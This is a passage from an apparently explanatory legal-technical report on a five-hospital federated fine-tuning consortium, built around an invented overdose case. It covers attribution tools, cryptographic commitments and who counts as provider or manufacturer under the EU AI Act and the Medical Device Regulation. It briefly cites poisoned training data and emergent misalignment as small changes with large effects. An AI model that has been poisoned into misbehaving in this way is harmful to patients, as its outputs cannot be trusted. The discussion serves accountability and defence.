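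The closest tool for language models is *ProToken* (Gill, Humayun and colleagues, 2026). For each word or word fragment of an answer, it calculates what selected parts of the joint model would have produced with each participant's parameters in place of the combined ones. It measures how strongly each participant's version supports the word that the joint model chose, then adds up the results over the whole answer. ProToken identified the right participants 98.62 per cent of the time on average, with a range of 40 to 100 per cent, and took one or two seconds per answer. With 55 participants, its accuracy was 92 to 95 per cent.

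These are impressive figures for an easy version of the problem. Gill and colleagues planted a fixed response in some participants' data so that they would know the right answer in advance, then checked whether ProToken found its source. The main accuracy test used only five inputs for each combination of model and subject, and the models had at most 1 billion parameters. A dosing habit that several hospitals share to some extent would probably be harder to trace than a sentence that appeared in only two participants' data.

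ProToken also divides 100 per cent of the responsibility among the participants, so one of them always ranks as the most responsible, even if the error was already in the base model. An investigator should at least test the base model on the same patient's notes before accusing a hospital. The method relies on the joint parameters being a weighted average of the participants' parameters. They are not when the coordinator averages an adapter's two tables separately, so ProToken might be less accurate in that case.

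Both methods need each participant's separate update or model, so neither works if secure aggregation has hidden them. But storing updates in readable form would let anyone who breaks into the coordinator's server use them to try to reconstruct patient data.

### Signed commitments and protected hardware

Retraining and scores are of little use if a party can replace the files after the accident. A signed commitment lets the others detect this. Before training, E computes a short digital fingerprint of its dataset or update, signs it and gives it to the others. The fingerprint reveals practically nothing about the patients, but if E later changes even one dose, the file no longer matches. Computing it takes little work, though E has to keep the original file for the comparison. A match proves that the file is unchanged, but its contents may still have been wrong.

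More elaborate systems check some property of an update without opening it. In VeilFL, each participant splits its update between two servers, which jointly check that its overall size is below a limit. Participants remain anonymous. If one breaks the rules, a committee can link its faults without learning its name, and a separate committee can identify it only after a set number of faults. The extra work adds about 2 milliseconds to preparing a submission and 3 to verifying it. Mishra and colleagues do not cover harmful updates that stay within the size limit, as E's might well have done. They measure size as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an update that changes 100 parameters by 0.05 each has size 0.5. An update that changes a single parameter by 0.40 has a smaller size, 0.4, even if that parameter matters a great deal to kidney patients.

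Five hospitals that know each other hardly need anonymity, but they could still use divided keys. The coordinator would store the updates encrypted, and several parties would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them after an accident.

Participants can also prove that the statistics they report are within the possible range. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (Ali, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) uses such proofs in a system that compares a model's results for different groups of people. The system requires 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary federated training. A hospital with 400 kidney patients could prove that it had reported between 0 and 400 errors among them, but the number could still be false.

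Hardware attestation proves which program ran. Some processors have a protected area designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read its contents, and they can sign a statement that identifies the software inside it. The coordinator could combine the updates there, and the hospitals could check that it had used the agreed weights. Such hardware can have security flaws, and *DIST-FL* (2026) is an attempt to make this kind of aggregation more secure. The overhead depends on the processor and the size of the model. Attestation does not look for the cause of an error, so it has no accuracy figure to compare with ProToken's. The attestation would still be valid if E used the agreed software to train on wrong doses.

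### What a court could learn about hospital E

Suppose, as above, that 40 of 50 models retrained with E's data give the wrong dose, compared with 5 of 50 retrained without it. A court could reasonably find that E's data mattered, although how convincing the evidence has to be depends on who bears the burden of proof. Signed commitments would help show that the test used the original records. High scores from stored updates would add some support but would be weak evidence alone, since nobody has shown that such scores work for honest mistakes in a model of this size.

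None of this would show that E was careless. E might have a dialysis unit whose records contain doses that were right for patients on dialysis. If the joint model then suggested such a dose for B's patient, who was not on dialysis, E's data would have caused the error even though the data contained no mistakes. To find E careless, the court would have to know what E had promised to check, what it did check and whether a competent hospital would have noticed the problem.

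| Finding | Did E's data matter? | Was E careless? |
|---|---|---|
| The error is common with E and rare without it, and E's records are correct | Probably | Not on this evidence, unless E should have seen that others would misread the records |
| The error is common with E and rare without it, and E skipped a promised check that would have found wrong doses | Probably | Yes |
| E skipped the check and its records contain wrong doses, but the error is just as common without E | Not shown; another hospital may have had the same fault | Yes |
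| E's updates score high, but nobody has retrained the model or examined E's files | Possibly | Unknown |
| E's file matches its signed commitment | Unknown | Unknown, but E has not altered the file since |

The two questions also need different evidence. A court could judge whether E was careless mostly from E's own files, its staff and its promises to the other hospitals, even if the coordinator had kept nothing. To judge whether E's data mattered, it would need stored updates or the other hospitals' cooperation in retraining. Without either, a court might establish that E kept its dosing records badly and still be unable to tell whether this affected B's patient.

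## Who counts as the provider under the EU AI Act

A court might never learn whether hospital E's records contributed to the wrong dose, but that matters less under the EU AI Act, because its main duties apply before any harm occurs and depend on each party's role. Most of these duties fall on the provider. Among the provider's duties, Hacker and Holweg (2025), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, mention technical documentation, an assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and continuing risk management. A deployer has fewer duties, mostly about how it uses the system.

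### What the definition requires

Under Article 3(3), a provider is "a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" that meets two conditions:

1. It develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model (one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks), or has one developed.
2. It places the system or model on the market, or puts the system into service, under its own name or trademark.

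It makes no difference whether the provider charges money.

*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) loosely describes providers as those who make AI systems and deployers as those who use them. This works for a company that builds and sells software, but all five hospitals help to make the joint model, and they are not all providers. Hospital E trains the model on its own records, which is arguably a kind of development, but it fails the second condition because it doesn't release the joint model under its own name. The coordinator could meet the first condition without training anything, because having someone else develop the model is enough.

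Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity. A non-profit coordinator that gives the joint model to five hospitals would take a risk by arguing that it has no commercial activity. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list many ways to place a model on the market, including copying it onto a customer's own computers and using it in internal processes that are essential to a service for others. Writing discharge instructions could well be such a process. The argument is weaker still for an AI system, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use and does not mention commercial activity.

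### The model and the system built on it

A model needs other components, such as a user interface, before it becomes an AI system. At hospital B, the joint model is a file of parameters. The system is the program that fetches a patient's notes, passes them to the model with instructions and shows the model's draft to a clinician. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for systems, and the two can have different providers, as the law firm CMS notes in *General-purpose AI models*.

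Who provides the system therefore depends on what the coordinator releases. If it supplies a finished drafting program under its own name, it is the provider of the system and B is only a deployer. If it releases just the joint model and B's staff build the program around it, B is both the provider and the deployer of that system. If A and C also built programs, there would be three systems with three providers, all relying on the same model.

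The Act's strictest rules for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk, including medical devices that need an assessment by an outside body. According to *PoCoFL* (2026), a paper on verifying federated training, these rules take effect for regulated products such as medical devices on 2 August 2028.

The rules for models apply only if the model is general-purpose. The European Commission generally assumes that a model is general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't count as general-purpose, however much computing power went into it. The joint model probably still counts, because an adapter for medication instructions leaves the original parameters in place. If the fine-tuning had left it unable to do anything else, only the rules for systems would apply.

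| Party | What it develops or has developed | Does it release this, or put it into service, under its own name? | Likely role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The base model | Yes, as a download | Provider of the base model |
| Coordinator | The joint model, and perhaps a drafting program | Yes | Provider of the program, if it releases one. Provider of the joint model only if the fine-tuning changed the base model significantly |
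| Hospital B | Part of the joint model, and perhaps its own drafting program | Only its own program | Deployer, and also provider of the program if B built it |
| A hospital that only contributes updates | Part of the joint model | No | Neither provider nor deployer |

The supplier remains the provider of the base model even if it uploads the model to a website that somebody else runs. However, a supplier may release a model outside the EU and clearly rule out its use in the EU. If the coordinator or B still builds that model into a system for use in the EU, the European Commission would treat the builder of the system as the provider of the model too. The builder would then have to document training it took no part in, so the coordinator should check the licence before choosing a base model.

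### A consortium as provider

Under paragraph 51 of the European Commission's guidelines, when a consortium has different people or organisations develop a general-purpose model for it and then places the model on the market, the coordinator is usually the provider. Depending on the case, the consortium itself might be the provider instead.

The definition suggests asking who commissioned the training, who decided on the release and whose name is on the model, although the paragraph doesn't list any facts to consider. In the invented case, the non-profit coordinator is the obvious candidate because it selected the base model, combined the updates and released the result. If hospital A took over as coordinator, it would be the candidate, even though it is also a contributor. The consortium would be a stronger candidate if a board of all five hospitals decided on each release and the model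 carried the consortium's name.

If the five hospitals never set up a company or an association, their consortium would have no legal personality, so it could not normally sign a contract or owe a debt in its own name. The words "other body" in Article 3(3) seem wide enough to cover it, and paragraph 51 doesn't make legal personality a condition. But a regulator needs someone who can receive an order and carry it out. If the consortium had no staff or money of its own, the regulator would have to turn to the coordinator or the members, and the guidelines contain no rule for choosing among them. The hospitals could name a provider in their agreement, which would be useful evidence of who was meant to do the work, but a contract cannot override the Act's definition.

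The guidelines are also only the European Commission's interpretation of the Act. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but they do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines do not apply to other EU laws, including those on liability, so even if the coordinator is the provider under the Act, it does not necessarily owe anyone the €1 million.

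The guidelines on general-purpose AI are dated 18 July 2025, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2025), a law firm's update, gives the same publication date. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 18 July 2026 and, further down the same page, 28 April 2026, but these dates are almost certainly mistakes. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), a summary from the University of Trento, puts the formal adoption in November 2025 and describes the same tests. In August 2026 the European Commission's website still offered the 2025 guidelines, and there is no sign that the text has changed.

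### When fine-tuning creates a new provider

Paragraph 51 helps to identify the provider of a consortium's model, but the five hospitals only modified a model that already had a provider. The law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the Act does not settle who is responsible after such a change. The European Commission considers a modifier the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (large-scale risk from the most advanced models). Its indicative threshold is that the modification used more than a third of the computing operations used to train the original model.

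The guidelines include a formula for estimating the number of operations for an ordinary language model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) that the model processes in training. The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out the adjustments.

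Suppose the supplier trained the 8-billion-parameter base model on 15 trillion tokens. That took about

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations,

and a third of this is 2.4 × 10²³. The five hospitals have 100,000 records. If each has 1,000 tokens and the hospitals go through them five times, the model reads 500 million tokens, which takes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁸) = 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations.

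This is a ten-thousandth of the threshold, so the hospitals would have to go through their records 50,000 times instead of five to reach it. It is also an overestimate, because training an adapter skips some of the calculations for the frozen parameters.

If the supplier has not disclosed how much computing it used and the coordinator cannot estimate the amount, the threshold for a model like this one is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². The hospitals would still use about 1/1,400 of that. How they divide the work does not matter, because when someone makes a model by averaging several sets of parameters, the operations that went into all of them count under the guidelines.

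The European Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same data takes more computing. A fixed threshold could therefore count a small change to a large model but miss a big change to a small one. The Commission accepts that few modifications may reach the threshold at present, and says in its online FAQ that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

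Under this approach, the coordinator is not the provider of the joint model. The supplier keeps its duties for the base model but may not know that the hospitals fine-tuned it. Nobody has a provider's duties for what the fine-tuning changed, unless the rules for the system impose them.

An institution that becomes a provider by modifying a model has duties only for its own changes. It would have to describe the fine-tuning and the new sources of data, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These records would help an investigator find out what went into the joint model. But the provider would have to evaluate the model for dangers and reduce them only if the model posed a systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The base model used less than a tenth of that. The coordinator could also avoid most of the documentation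 by releasing the joint model under a free and open-source licence. So even a much lower threshold for counting as a provider would not have obliged anyone to test the joint model on kidney patients. Any such obligation would have to come from the duties of whoever provides the drafting program.

### Compute as a measure of changed behaviour

The legal scholar Hacker and the management scholar Holweg object that the amount of computing is a poor measure of how far a model's behaviour has changed. They point to emergent misalignment and poisoned training data, where a small intervention can have large effects, as in the experiments described earlier. Such interventions use far less than a third of the original computing. Some changes, such as new standing instructions to the model, involve no training at all.

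Hacker and Holweg consider two simple rules before offering their own. The first would treat all fine-tuning as substantial until tests showed that the risks had stayed the same. This fits the purpose of the Act, but many small organisations could not afford the tests. The second, which is roughly the Commission's approach, would treat small changes as insubstantial by default. It is cheap and predictable, and they agree that it has some basis in the Act, whose rule on substantial modifications mentions only high-risk systems. But they worry that it overlooks dangerous changes.

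Their alternative, "compute and consequence scanning", keeps the one-third threshold but also counts a modifier below it as a provider if a technically informed review finds that the modification creates major risks. The review borrows from failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to rank possible failures by severity, frequency and ease of detection. Hacker and Holweg were responding to a draft of April 2025, but their objection still applies because the final guidelines kept the one-third threshold for modifiers, as Orrick reports in *EU Commission* (2025).

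For the five hospitals, such a review would probably find a major risk. An overdose can kill, and it could happen to any patient with poor kidney function who takes the drug. A fluent draft with one wrong number is also easy to approve. The coordinator would then be the provider of the joint model, despite using a ten-thousandth of the threshold.

One of Hacker and Holweg's examples supports this result. A model fine-tuned on news reports falsely accuses a person of a crime, and they find a substantial modification, however little computing the fine-tuning took. In another example, a company connects a language model to outdated maintenance manuals, and its workers get hurt. Hacker and Holweg would not treat this company as a new model provider, because the mistake lies in the system and ordinary liability law already gives the company a reason to use the right manuals. One could argue that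 the wrong dose is the same kind of mistake, but the hospitals changed the model's parameters, whereas the maintenance system only looks up documents.

The modifier would presumably carry out the review that this test requires, and it has an obvious interest in finding nothing. Hacker and Holweg themselves think firms should arrange their affairs to avoid becoming providers. Federated training makes the review harder because the coordinator has to judge the consequences of records it has never seen, whereas it can add up computing operations without seeing any records. The European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do and may change its approach. Compute is a very poor measure of risk to patients, but two people counting the operations in the same training run should get much the same answer.

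Under Article 25, a company that puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system becomes the provider, and Hacker and Holweg would also extend this rule to general-purpose models. A coordinator that named the joint model after itself would then be the provider even if it had changed almost nothing. They add that the coordinator could avoid this by choosing a made-up name, which makes the rule easy to follow and to evade.

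### One provider or several

It is still unclear whether several parties can be the provider together. Woisetschläger, Mertel and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning and AI Regulation in the European Union*, think they cannot. They accept that the server operator (the coordinator, in the invented case) and the institutions that train on their own data could all fit the definition. But in their view the Act focuses on the secure design of the whole system and on one central provider. The Act has no "joint providership" equivalent to the joint controllers in EU data protection law, who share responsibility for processing personal data. Woisetschläger and colleagues therefore want to narrow the definition, in light of its purpose, to the server operator.

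Their paper cites the 2021 proposal for the Act, but the final wording supports their view. The data protection definition of a controller begins with the same list of persons and bodies as Article 3(3), then adds "alone or jointly with others". Lawmakers could have used those words in Article 3(3) to create a shared role, but they left them out.

Even without a joint role, a model might have more than one provider. If the joint model came out under the names of all five hospitals, each would seem to fit the definition, and a court could hold that each had all the duties. There would then be no rule for dividing the work among them. Paragraph 51 of the guidelines suggests a different reading, since it mentions the coordinator and the consortium as possible providers but not the individual members. It concerns only general-purpose models, but the Act defines the provider of a model and the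 provider of a system in the same sentence, so the same reading would probably apply to both.

There is also a practical case for choosing the coordinator, because it has the combined model before anyone else and can test it and withhold it from all five hospitals at once. In the earlier case of two harmless updates, the coordinator could have seen the danger, although C and D could not.

Treating the coordinator as the provider works least well for training data. For high-risk systems, Article 10 of the Act requires providers to govern their training data, which includes examining it for possible bias. The coordinator cannot open E's records or correct them. Woisetschläger and colleagues admit that what the provider can control is inconsistent with what it is responsible for. If E's doses were wrong, the coordinator might be in breach of the Act for an error that only E could have found.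 E would have none of a provider's duties, and so less reason to check its records.

This objection is serious, but it does not defeat the proposal. A car maker does not run its suppliers' factories either, yet it can refuse parts that arrive without test results. The coordinator can likewise refuse an update until E has run the agreed checks on its dosing records and reported the results. Woisetschläger and colleagues propose something similar, with terms that oblige the institutions to report to the server operator and technical tools that reduce the need to trust them. They warn that if the operator specifies in detail how the others must handle their data, it could become the controller under data protection law, with the others as processors acting on its behalf.

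The technical tools are still limited. Researchers have looked for ways to audit each step of the training, but according to Woisetschläger and colleagues, preventing institutions from tampering with their data remains an open problem. *PoCoFL* describes a method that lets an institution prove it followed a chosen training policy without showing its data. The paper adds that such a proof does not by itself make it lawful to use the model. Like the proofs described earlier, it also cannot rule out wrong doses in E's records.

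The same research group is more optimistic in a position paper for the 2025 NeurIPS conference on machine learning. According to AI World, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2025) argue that federated learning directly addresses the Act's data governance requirements, especially in fields such as health, where institutions cannot pool their data. This is plausible for access to data, but federated learning does not help the coordinator check whether E recorded the right doses. AI World similarly notes that cooperative training does not settle who is accountable.

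In their 2024 paper, Woisetschläger and colleagues treat hospitals as a special case. When thousands of phones train a model, the server operator has to take all the responsibility. Hospitals are longer-term partners and already have procedures for keeping medical records, so they could take on some of the responsibility for the data. But if the coordinator is the only provider, the hospitals' responsibility has to come from their agreement with it. E's duty to check its data would then be to the coordinator, which would have to decide whether to act if E skipped the checks.

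## How duties under the AI Act move after release

The provider of an AI system can change after release. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a hospital that uses someone else's system can take over the provider's duties by renaming the system, modifying it substantially or giving it a new purpose. The EU amended the article in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI". The AI Act Service Desk's official online edition, *Article 25*, contains the current text.

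These rules apply to finished systems, so suppose the coordinator supplies a complete drafting program under its own name and hospital C uses it. Suppose also that the program is classed as high-risk, a classification that depends mainly on medical-device law.

### Renaming, retuning and triage

If C puts its own name or trademark on the program, it becomes the provider even if it changes nothing else. C and the coordinator can agree that the coordinator keeps the provider's duties. Article 25 mentions this option only for rebranding. It is unclear whether a regulator has to accept such an agreement or whether the agreement only settles which of the two does the work.

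Retuning is harder to judge. A change after release counts as a substantial modification if it meets two conditions, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE). First, the provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Second, the change either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Whoever makes such a change becomes the provider of the modified system, which needs a new conformity assessment.

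This test has no computing threshold, so C can become the provider of the drafting program through even a small amount of retuning on its own patients' data.

In the earlier case of two harmless updates, C's records contained no reminders to check kidney function because a pharmacist there checks every kidney patient. Retuning on those records could remove the reminder from C's drafts. If the coordinator had relied on the reminder to meet the Act's requirement of human oversight, the change would affect compliance and C would become the provider. C would then have to carry out a new assessment, in which it could argue that its pharmacist makes the reminder unnecessary. However, Schnurr points to EU guidance on product rules under which a modifier need not repeat tests of anything the modification leaves unaffected.

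Suppose instead that C retunes the model every year on its latest discharge letters and notices no difference. Schnurr describes a similar case in which a retailer regularly retrains a hiring system on the last twelve months of applications. Its performance may shift slightly between demographic groups, and Schnurr considers it unclear whether this is a routine update or a substantial modification. Several small changes might also add up to a large one, so he suggests periodically reviewing their combined effect, though this would add to the cost of compliance.

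The coordinator can influence in advance whether a hospital's retuning counts as a substantial modification. In its initial assessment, it could allow local retuning as long as the retuned model still passes a fixed set of tests on kidney patients. A hospital that stayed within those limits would probably not have made a substantial modification. But the coordinator would then remain the provider of local versions it had never seen, so it has a reason to keep the limits narrow. Narrow limits shift the work of reassessment to hospitals that may have less experience of it.

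C could also become the provider without retraining anything, by using the program to decide which emergency patients need treatment first. Annex III of the Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use. If the program was not high-risk before, C becomes the provider by changing the program's purpose to a high-risk one. If the program was already high-risk, C becomes the provider because the new purpose is a substantial modification.

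C's status is less clear if a few nurses start pasting emergency notes into the program on their own initiative. Schnurr discusses a company that gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant, which some personnel staff then use to summarise and compare job applications. He doubts that this clearly makes the company a provider, and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. C would have a weaker argument that it is not a provider if its managers knew about the practice and let it continue.

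### What the coordinator owes the new provider

Once C becomes the provider of its version, the coordinator no longer is. It remains the provider of the program that the other hospitals use. Article 25(2) also obliges it to cooperate closely with C and give C the information, technical access and other help that C needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendment spells out three things that this includes where relevant:

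- **Technical documentation:** C needs enough to assess whether the system complies. The coordinator's test results and its records of how it made the joint model would be obvious examples.
- **Known limitations and failure modes:** If the coordinator had tested the program on only a handful of kidney patients, it would have to tell C.
- **Targeted technical access, including for testing and validation:** C might need the coordinator's test software to compare its retuned version with the original on the same cases.

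The word "known" limits what C can expect. A coordinator that never looked at kidney patients separately has no dosing failures to report, although it knows that it did not make that check. It also cannot describe faults in hospital E's records if nobody outside E has seen them. Article 25 also protects trade secrets and confidential business information, so C may have to accept a summary of some documents.

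The coordinator does not have to give this help if it has clearly specified that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". That wording fits only a program that was not high-risk until C used it for triage, so a coordinator whose program was high-risk from the beginning probably could not refuse to help after C renamed or retuned it. Schnurr adds that the Act leaves open where the provider has to state the restriction, what form it should take and whether technical safeguards have to back it up.

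The coordinator may not know that it owes C help. According to Schnurr, the Act does not appear to require a modifier to tell the original provider about the change. If the coordinator later found a fault, it might send C a correction for the original program without realising that C no longer used that program.

### Whether hospital E is a supplier

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, AI model, tools, services, components or processes for it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act.

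The 2026 amendment added "AI model" to the list. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March, in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, that European Parliament officials wanted the cooperation duty to cover providers of general-purpose models. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. So the article seems to cover the supplier of the five hospitals' base model, even though the coordinator simply downloaded it.

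Hospital E sent updates, which are not on the list. *Recital 88*, an explanatory passage that precedes the Act's articles and is reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives some support for treating E as a supplier anyway. It mentions components and processes that the provider incorporates for purposes including "model training, model retraining". E computed its update for training, and the coordinator incorporated it into the joint model. On this reading, E is a third party that supplies a component, or at least carries out part of a process.

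There is a reasonable case against this. The article lists models and tools but not data or updates, although lawmakers knew that AI developers obtain data from others. A component usually remains identifiable after installation, whereas E's update is averaged with others and can no longer be identified. E also might not be a third party, because if the consortium as a whole is the provider, E is part of the provider.

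The wider reading is more convincing if the coordinator alone is the provider, because the coordinator would then be accountable for records that only E can examine. Article 25(4) is meant to give providers the assistance they need to comply, so excluding the party whose help the coordinator needs most would be odd. If the consortium is the provider, the narrower reading fits the words better, but in that case the consortium's members already hold the records between them.

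If E is a supplier, it needs a written agreement about what it will disclose, and Schnurr (2026) argues in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that the parties cannot waive the duty. If E is not a supplier, the coordinator has to negotiate for the same promises, and E may refuse.

Schnurr writes that even a supplier has to tell the provider only what the provider needs to meet a particular duty under the Act, and proposes that the provider should be able to ask for more when an input has more influence on the system's risks. This proposal would be hard to apply to E, because secure aggregation would hide how much E's update influenced the joint model. The coordinator could at least justify asking how E checked its dosing records, since it has no other way to find out.

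E's patient files are sensitive, and for such information Schnurr suggests that a trusted third party could check the material and report the result to the provider. Article 25(4) does not provide for this, but the parties could arrange it by contract. An auditor could then compare a sample of E's records with the dosing guidelines and tell the coordinator how many errors it found, without sharing any patient data.

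If hospital B builds its own program around the joint model, B is the provider, the coordinator is B's supplier, and E is the coordinator's supplier. Schnurr thinks a provider cannot be expected to make a separate agreement with everyone further back in the supply chain, because it may not know who they are. He recommends that each party deal only with its direct suppliers, who would collect what they need from their own suppliers. B would ask the coordinator about the dosing records, and the coordinator would ask E. But Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) mostly does not specify what the coordinator could demand from E in this case.

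He would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider about the high-risk system, although the wording of Article 25(4) contains no such limit. A company that puts a base model online for anyone to download would then usually owe the coordinator nothing under the article. That is sensible where a supplier cannot know who uses its model. It also suits large technology companies, and Apple and Microsoft, both CERRE members, were among those that supported the paper or commented on it.

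### What hospital B owes as a deployer

If B uses the coordinator's program as supplied, it has only a deployer's duties. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) sets out the main duties Article 26 places on deployers of high-risk systems. They would apply to B's discharge instructions roughly as follows.

| Duty | What it could mean at hospital B |
|---|---|
| Follow the provider's instructions | If the instructions require a check of kidney function before anyone approves a dose, B has to make that check part of its routine |
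| Ensure human oversight | B has to train the clinicians who review drafts and make sure that they can reject them |
| Use relevant input data, where B controls the data | The program should receive the patient's latest kidney test, not one from two years ago |
| Monitor the system | B should look for repeated dosing errors and suspend use if the program poses a risk |
| Keep the automatic logs for at least six months | B should be able to retrieve the records that the program made when it drafted the instructions |

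The duty about input data covers the notes that B gives the program when requesting a draft, not the records that E used for training. This duty could matter a great deal to an investigation. If B's software had left the kidney test out of the notes, the program might have stated the wrong dose however good E's records were. Logs that included the notes would show the omission at once, and could spare an investigator months of retraining the model to find out whether E was involved.

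The Act's six-month minimum may be too short for that purpose, because a patient might not connect an injury with the discharge instructions until later. However, the logs can contain personal data, and Teichmann notes that keeping them raises data protection questions. B could reasonably decide to preserve the relevant logs as soon as anyone reports a suspected error.

B contributed 30 per cent of the training records, but its duties under Article 26 are the same as those of a hospital that contributed none and uses the same program. The article also does not require B to repeat the coordinator's tests before using the program.

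### A planned update that affects other systems

Even when every party follows these rules, a change can cause trouble elsewhere. Schnurr gives the hypothetical case of a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors for its surgical patients:

1. Before the operation, one system estimates the patient's risk of death within 30 days and of major complications.
2. During the operation, another suggests how much anaesthetic to give, and is more cautious with patients who have a high risk score.
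3. On the ward, a third watches for signs that the patient is getting worse. It raises the alarm sooner for patients with a high risk score and later for those with a low one, to avoid too many false alarms.
4. A fourth uses the ward system's estimates to help staff allocate beds and decide when patients can go home.

The vendor of the risk estimator then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients. The update makes the scores more accurate for elderly people, and the vendor had described it in a plan for future changes, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the vendors of the anaesthesia and ward systems tested their products with the old scores, and the same score may now mean something different.

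Suppose the ward system treats a risk above 10 per cent as high. An elderly patient who would have scored 12 per cent before the update now scores 8 per cent. The new score may well be more accurate, but the ward system's vendor set its alarm limits using patients who scored 8 per cent under the old version, who may have been healthier than this one. The alarm could therefore come too late, even though the ward system itself has not changed.

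Schnurr has no data on how often this happens and leaves open who should be responsible. The vendor of the risk estimator improved its own product and followed its plan. The ward system's vendor may not have known about the update. The hospital connected the systems, so it was in the best position to see that one change could affect the others. Its duty to monitor each system should give it some chance of noticing late alarms, but only after the update is in use.

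The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification cover interconnected systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. This helps determine whether the high-risk rules apply, but not who has to retest the ward system after somebody else's update.

The same thing could happen with the joint model. Suppose B has added a filter that blocks any draft without the phrase "check kidney function". The coordinator releases a better version that writes "adjust for renal impairment" instead, and the filter starts blocking good drafts. Staff might well switch the filter off. If a later draft then stated a dose with no warning at all, nothing would be left to stop it. The coordinator could reduce this risk by giving the hospitals each new version some weeks before they have to install it, so that B could test it with its filter.

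### Dates and missing guidance

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. C's triage system could therefore come under the rules eight months before a drafting program that is high-risk only as a medical device. If B's patient had received the wrong dose in December 2026, neither B nor the coordinator would have breached Article 25 or 26.

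The amending regulation postponed both dates. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the technical standards and the national bodies meant to supervise and assess AI systems were late. A provider that follows the standards can presume that it complies with the requirements they cover. By October 2026 only one standard had appeared, on quality management, and the European Parliament's research service reports that the others were still in development.

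Official guidance is also late. In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* (2025), the European Commission promised separate guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification. Neither seems to have appeared, even in draft, by the end of November 2026. The Commission did publish its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May. In November it released a draft questionnaire for deployers that have to assess the effect of certain Annex III systems on fundamental rights, which is open for comment until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*).

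Schnurr wants the guidelines on substantial modification to list changes that do and do not count, with worked examples. Medical-device regulators already have something similar for software, including a flowchart. For the five hospitals, the most useful entry would cover fine-tuning with local patient records. Schnurr says fine-tuning on different data may alter a system's risks, but C would still have to work out whether its own patients are different enough.

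## Who is the manufacturer when hospitals build a medical device together

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply until 2027 or 2028, but medical-device law already applies, and its main duties fall on the manufacturer. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation, defines the manufacturer as a natural or legal person who makes a device, or has one designed or made, and markets it under its own name or trademark.

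The definition of a manufacturer is close to the AI Act's definition of a provider, but a manufacturer must be a natural or legal person, while a provider can also be an "other body". If the five hospitals never set up a company or an association, their consortium could perhaps be the provider but not the manufacturer. The non-profit coordinator would be the manufacturer if it supplied the drafting program under its own name, even free of charge. Hospital E would not be the manufacturer, because it only contributes updates and markets nothing.

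### When the drafting program is a device

Software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease. General-purpose software is not a device, even when a hospital uses it. The supplier of the base model is therefore not a device manufacturer unless it promotes the model for medical use.

Whether the drafting program is a medical device depends largely on what the coordinator says it is for. If a doctor has already chosen every dose and the program only puts the prescriptions into plain language, the coordinator could argue that it is a writing aid with no medical purpose. If the program is meant to work out a dose from the patient's notes, it helps treat the patient, so it is a device. The program in the invented case fills in doses, so it fits the second description better.

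The program's intended purpose depends on the instructions, the promotional material and the manufacturer's own clinical evaluation, as well as on what the coordinator calls it. If a brochure advertised the program as adapting doses to kidney function, the coordinator would find it hard to defend calling it a writing aid.

### What the manufacturer has to do

The regulation sorts software into risk classes by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs treatment decisions is in class IIa by default, in IIb if those decisions could seriously damage a patient's health, and in III if they could cause death or irreversible damage. An overdose can kill, so the drafting program could well be in one of the two higher classes. All three classes require the involvement of a notified body (an independent organisation that assesses devices) before release.

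The coordinator would have to manage risks, evaluate the clinical evidence, keep technical documentation and run a quality management system. It has few patient records, so it would need the hospitals' help with the evidence. Its quality system must also cover how it selects and controls suppliers. If E counts as a supplier, the coordinator cannot excuse itself by saying it never saw E's records, because it should have had a way to control their quality.

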